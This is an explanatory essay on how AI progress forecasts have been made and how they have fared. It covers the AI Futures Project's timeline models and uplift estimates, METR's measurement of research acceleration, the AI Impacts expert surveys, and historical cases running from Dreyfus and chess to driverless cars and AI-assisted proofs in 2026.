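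The list of missing abilities included feedback, but such lists tend to leave others out. Epoch AI's example of podcast interviews suggests that people often notice a missing ability only after systems have gained the more obvious ones. Forecasts based on these lists therefore tend to be too early.

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this with the last row of their list. Lifland also pushed his overall median to 2030, partly because of what the model might have missed, and by August 2026 he was glad he had. He had described the problem in April 2025, when he wrote that benchmark progress kept surprising him while its effect on real work was smaller than he expected. He wondered whether he was underestimating work that is hard to describe as "tasks".

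An allowance of 5.5 months is still hard to justify, because nobody can measure the size of an unknown gap. A forecaster could estimate it roughly by checking how much old lists left out. If they typically missed a third of what turned out to matter, the allowance should be about half the total time forecast for the listed gaps, which would be 18.5 months for Lifland instead of 5.5. Forecasters would also need a test for each milestone, but Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that most of their gaps had no existing benchmark that could show when they had closed.

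### The AI Futures Model drops the list

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, and a manager could judge this one without counting agents.

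The new model tracks effective compute rather than estimating each missing ability separately. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and simulates how automation speeds up the research that increases effective compute. Its dates were later than those of April 2025 mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

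The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With plain exponential growth, the December version gave 2042 as the arrival date for the automated coder, more than a decade after Kokotajlo's median of late 2029.

Forecasters soon moved their dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Models had been improving faster than forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

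Time horizons became harder to measure as forecasters came to depend on them more. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, few of the remaining tasks were long, and METR had sometimes guessed how long a person would need for them.

### Replacing time horizons with uplift

In August 2026 AI Futures Project listed two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how fast the curve bends upwards. The forecasters added two other ways to judge how far away an automated coder was. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of model capabilities. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding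 uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

An engineer who gets no help has an uplift of 1, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Then

months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model also lets the doubling time change as AI takes over more coding and research.

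The current uplift is the forecast's weakest input. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. Starting the forecast from 1.2 times moves its date to May 2029, and starting from 4 times moves it to September 2027.

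Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, and AI Futures Project admits that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

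The model no longer had a list of gaps, but the forecasters still considered missing abilities when they adjusted its results. Lifland moved his dates later because useful training data might become scarce. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, suggested that the last obstacle might be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether a system reasons soundly and does what its users want. Neither had a row of its own in April 2025. The gap Halstead suggested becomes easier to see once models can write the code.

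### The November 2026 update

The latest forecast came three months later. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone must be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their August model, the chance of this by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive ones. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely only on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will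 outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028.

The forecasters reached the 2027 date in two ways. Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. They also kept only those of their old simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because progress was accelerating less steeply in those runs than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

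Selecting runs like this is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound. But when something happens that the model gave a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, and all the remaining runs would share its errors. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

METR's estimate is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

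Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepted METR's findings and then had doubts. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for faster progress, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If Anthropic doubled its computing power for experiments relative to its trend, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to do this.

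Tadepalli also distrusts the uplift that staff report, which reached 12 times in informal polls at Anthropic in October. Even an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. The OpenAI question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher, though far below 7.

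The part of the forecast about all intellectual work also depends on the assumption that a system superhuman at AI research will soon be superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this assumption, because other fields may need data that nobody has collected. Tadepalli also notes that METR's report contains no evidence about it.

The faster progress METR measured on well-defined tasks is good evidence that the time-horizon gap, Lifland's largest in 2025, is closing quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the feedback-loops gap, for which the April 2025 estimates ranged from 3 to 18 months, because the tasks METR could measure mostly had clear answers. A forecaster who used a single pace of progress instead of a list of gaps would miss this difference, and could predict an early date for work that the measurements hardly covered.

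## How have earlier predictions from missing abilities turned out?

Many older predictions can now be checked, though it is too early to check the forecasts of superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028. Researchers were decades too pessimistic about mathematics and years too optimistic about household robots and driverless cars.

### Scoring a prediction fairly

A prediction can be scored only if it states an ability, a test that would show whether a system has it, and a date. "Machines will never really understand language" has no test or date, so its author can dismiss every new success as not real understanding. "By the end of 2030, no robot will fold a basket of mixed laundry as fast as a shop assistant" has both, so it can turn out to be wrong.

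Collections of famous predictions make experts look worse than they were, because people repeat the spectacular failures more often than the dull predictions that came true. Someone who said in 1970 that computers wouldn't be translating novels by 1980 was right, but people rarely quote predictions like that. Surveys are better evidence because the researchers fix the questions before they know the outcomes and keep every answer.

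A prediction that starts from a missing ability can make any of three claims:

- "Machines cannot do X now." A test on the day settles this, and the answer may be out of date a year later.
- "X will take a long time." This fails if X arrives well before the stated date.
- "This method can never do X." One success refutes it, but no number of failures can confirm it, because someone may still try a bigger or better version. Developers also keep changing the method. A language model of 2026 that runs code and learns from rewards is quite different from the GPT-3 that critics described in 2020.

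For forecasts stated as probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives 80% to something that doesn't scores 0.64. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

### What AI researchers expected

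The largest set of predictions that can be checked against outcomes comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. Each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 researchers.

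AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all of the 2016 survey's questions and got 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and collected about 250 estimates for each task. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another team recontacted some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. AI Impacts warns that this team reworded many questions, so most of its answers aren't directly comparable.

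Several milestones concern learning from very little data, the ability behind much of Steinhardt's list. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached. The numbers in brackets show how many people answered in 2016. The 2022 dates come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which uses only the answers of people asked to name a year. The last column is a rough judgement.

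| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a difficult, newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one document that exists in both languages | 2033 (35) | 2032 | Not shown |
| See one labelled picture of a new object, then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical person | 2025 (32) | 2027 | Probably met for photographs |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play | 2028 (44) | 2032 | Shown only for simple games |
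| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no knowledge of the particular game | 2023 (33) | 2027 | Not shown |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 (42) | 2032 | Not shown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 (30) | 2027 | Not shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 (45) | 2027 | Met in 2025 |
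| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and come up with the theorems too | 2059 (31) | 2037 | Proofs yes, choice of theorems unclear |

In 2023, researchers put the theorem milestone 22 years away and the other seven within ten years.

The milestones about learning from little data or practice are the hardest to score. Gemini translated Kalamang as well as one person who had the same grammar book, but nobody has compared a model with a team of experts. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's small games about as quickly as people do, but the milestone covers any computer game, including those that need fast reactions. EfficientZero practiced each Atari game for two hours, six times as long as the milestone allows. A frontier model might succeed in 20 minutes, but it would have read about the games during pretraining, which breaks the condition about prior knowledge.

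The Go milestone shows why some of these questions may never be answered. According to its description, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo had beaten Lee two months before the survey began. Once a machine could win after a hundred million games, few developers had a reason to spend years building one that could win after 50,000. The milestone covers only what a lab could do if it chose to, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it does mean their predictions can't be scored.

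### Right about how many, weaker on which

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 and found no consistent bias, with six milestones arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, reached a similar conclusion. By its count, labs had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the experts had expected about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

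The experts' score of 0.21 is only as good as the score from giving every milestone the same 31% chance, the share that labs actually met (0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21). That uniform forecast would have required knowing the share in advance, and the scoring method rounds the experts' probabilities down, which makes them somewhat less accurate. Still, most of the experts' success came from expecting about the right number of milestones. They also had some idea of which ones would come first, since shuffling their forecasts randomly among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31.

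The graders also had to make judgement calls. Alexander decided that AI could write a high-scoring school history essay by 2023, exactly when the experts had expected. Rethink Priorities decided that it couldn't yet, and a history teacher who marked a ChatGPT essay on the whaling industry gave it 5 out of 9.

The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had met nine of the milestones by 2023, all sooner than the panel expected. It had already met three of them when the panel answered. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the panel's median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the panel had put four to ten years away.

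"Nine early and none late" exaggerates the failure, though. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so in 2023 anything that had already happened counted as early and no forecast could have been late yet. The experts' stated uncertainty is better evidence, because they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a reasonable-sounding number of years rather than a date. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard problem will be right only if asked about six years before it is solved. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) compares forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys and finds that 15 had moved later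 since 2016, during some of the fastest progress the field had seen.

The wording of a question also changes the answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their survey respondents when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was in 17 years. They asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and those answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Because the forecast doubled with the format of the question, it can't reflect much knowledge about dates.

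AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

### Dreyfus on chess and common sense

The best-known argument from missing abilities began as a reply to overconfident predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus responded in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, where he pointed out that chess programs of the time were poor and that a ten-year-old had beaten one.

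This was true, but not for long. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new program from MIT, and lost.

Dreyfus's deeper argument was that programs following explicit rules should stall well short of human ability. He thought that a chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, without working through a list of moves, and that everyday common sense similarly depends on a body and years of practical experience, which nobody can write down as rules.

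Chess is evidence against this argument. Deep Blue won in 1997 without anything like a master's intuitive sense of the board. Dreyfus maintained that he had only been describing the programs of the 1960s, and on that reading Deep Blue's victory did not refute him. But he had used chess to illustrate what rule-following programs lacked, and Deep Blue showed that such programs could win without it.

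Dreyfus's argument about common sense has held up much better. From 1984, a project called Cyc employed people to write down common-sense facts and rules, but after decades of work it still couldn't hold an ordinary conversation. Language models can, and they learned to do it from examples rather than hand-written rules. Dreyfus was right about the method he was attacking, but readers who took him to mean that no computer would ever hold an ordinary conversation were wrong.

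It took 40 years for a computer to become chess champion, not the ten Simon predicted. The theorem took almost as long, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that an automated prover solved in 1996. Someone who read Dreyfus in 1965 and concluded only that ten years was too short would have made a better prediction than either Simon or Dreyfus.

### A test of common sense that fell without it

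In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to measure the missing ability, common sense. His test used Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque expected a machine to need common sense about objects and containers to get many of these right, since the grammar doesn't help and the answer isn't on the internet.

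At the first Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best program got 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019, a language model fine-tuned without hand-written rules about everyday objects reached about 90% on the standard set of 273 questions, close to human performance.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Gary Marcus and several researchers who had helped develop the challenge accepted that machines had passed it, but not that the machines had gained common sense. Other researchers had already built WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 similar problems, and filtered out those with statistical clues to the answer. The best model scored 79% on it in 2019, while people scored 94%.

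The claim that machines couldn't do this in 2011 was correct. The mistake was assuming that only a system with the missing ability could pass the test. A forecaster who predicted that machines wouldn't score 90% until they had common sense would have been badly wrong about when they would reach that score, but might still have been right about common sense.

### How fast would machines learn competition mathematics?

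MATH is a set of difficult high-school competition problems. When it was published in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of them. Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters through the company Hypermind to predict the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. They expected about 13% in 2022 and did not expect machines to pass 50% until 2025.

Minerva, a language model from Google, scored 50.3% in June 2022. The result was far outside the forecasters' ranges, and progress they had expected to take four years had taken about one. Steinhardt admitted that he had also underestimated progress.

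He then tried again with his research group, and this time they looked at what Minerva still lacked. Calculation errors cost it around 15 percentage points, and a calculator could probably fix them. Minerva also often found the right answer in one of its 256 attempts but failed to choose it, so a better way of choosing would help. Separately, the group extended the trend. The score had risen by 2.9 points a month, and if that slowed to 60% of the old pace, it would reach

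50.3 + 12 × 2.9 × 0.6 ≈ 71%

by June 2023. Steinhardt settled on a median of 73%, with an 80% chance that the score would fall between 55% and 90%. Hypermind's forecasters said 64%. The best score in June 2023 was about 70%.

The second forecast was much better, but the list of fixable errors doesn't fully explain the improvement. The extrapolation alone gave almost the same number, and the median on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 74%. Forecasters had also just seen a forecast turn out too low.

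Short-range forecasts have stayed fairly good since. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median participant in a survey of predictions for 2025 was roughly right on benchmark scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, in the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. So we can't use accuracy on the next year's scores to decide whose date for human-level AI to trust.

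Expert forecasts for 2026 may have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. Mineault and colleagues' figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos had reached roughly three hours by spring, and stronger models have followed it.

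### Driverless cars

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that programmers could hardly reduce to rules. In 2010, Google announced that its self-driving test cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if needed.

Forecasts then became too optimistic. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. In August 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. All three forecasts failed, and Ford's self-driving partner,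 Argo AI, shut down in 2022.

These forecasts came from people with a commercial interest, but independent researchers also took early dates seriously. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a 2018 survey that listed driverless cars among milestones that could plausibly arrive within three years. Its questions included whether level 4 cars, which drive themselves within a limited area or set of conditions, would arrive by the end of 2019, and level 5 cars, which have no such limits, by the end of 2021. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, ten months after the first date, and nobody has built a level 5 car.

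The forecasters had watched cars handle ordinary roads and assumed that the rest would follow quickly. But a taxi service needs cars that work through millions of miles of roadworks, fog and cyclists, which a short demonstration doesn't test. Driving and driving reliably enough to remove the driver were separate abilities, and the second took much longer to achieve. The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which version of the prediction is scored. Driverless taxis were running in an American city about a year after Urmson's deadline, but most of Lyft's rides still aren't driverless.

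### The proofs of November and December 2026

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues added a milestone that required AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human input. Examples include the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The AI researchers surveyed expected this milestone to take 27 years, until around 2050, which was longer than they expected for any of the other 38 tasks.

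Expectations had come down by 2025. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, well above the best human entrant's score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

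It happened a year later, in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

That same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson describes in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two sums computed from a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the same sum as the determinant with the minus signs changed to plus. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

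On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026). The model constructed spaces that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has confirmed the main result. The VP ≠ VNP proofs also have Lean versions.

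A sceptic who predicted over the summer that AI could only find counterexamples would have been proved wrong in about three months. In August, Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) noted that almost all AI proofs so far had been counterexamples. Finding one object that breaks a rule can be a matter of searching hard, whereas a proof that something always holds has to cover infinitely many cases. The Poincaré result is another counterexample, but the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many numbers, and VP ≠ VNP rules out every possible short calculation.

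If the 2025 panel's 60% is spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to about a 6% chance each year, so the panel considered what happened unlikely but not absurd. The 2023 respondents were off by 24 years. Even so, the results don't fully meet the older milestone for research mathematics, which requires a system to come up with theorems as well as prove them, because people had posed all three questions long before. The proofs refute the claim that original mathematical proof was decades away, but they don't show how well AI chooses what to work on.

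### A bet that ends in 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet on AI progress and agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even.

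Seven of the tasks are things that many competent people or professionals can do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
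- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs eight, so AI must manage at least one of these three even if it manages all the other tasks.

With a year to go, the computer-checked proofs of November and December make the last of the seven look close, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can learn simple new games. However, the words "bug-free" and "almost any" set a high standard, and a single invented court case could make Brundage lose a task. The judges may also have to decide whether a proof of a famous conjecture counts as a scientific discovery. Unlike most sceptics, Marcus made a prediction that can be proved wrong, because he chose abilities that language models lacked in 2024 and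 set a deadline.

### Which claims failed most often?

In this sample, predictions that machines would take a long time to gain an ability failed most often. They were wrong about the five milestones that ChatGPT met, the Putnam, research-level proofs and the Millennium Prize Problems, and the first MATH forecast was wrong too. Claims that machines could not yet do something were usually right when they were made. The clearest exceptions are the three milestones that the 2022 panel placed in the future although AI had already met them.

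The count partly reflects what people were asked, since almost all survey questions are about dates. Claims that a method can never do something appear only a few times here, and their record is no better. Deep Blue won at chess without a master's intuition, and the "fundamental" limits that a March 2026 survey inferred from ARC scores lasted eight months. Dreyfus's case against hand-written common sense still stands, but it was aimed at one specific method, and researchers got past the problem by switching to another.

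Forecasters also expected some things too soon. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found in 2023 that AI was ahead of the experts' forecasts in writing text and code but behind them in games and robotics. The gap between the two groups has widened since. In 2016 the experts expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop employee almost 38 years before they could do research mathematics.
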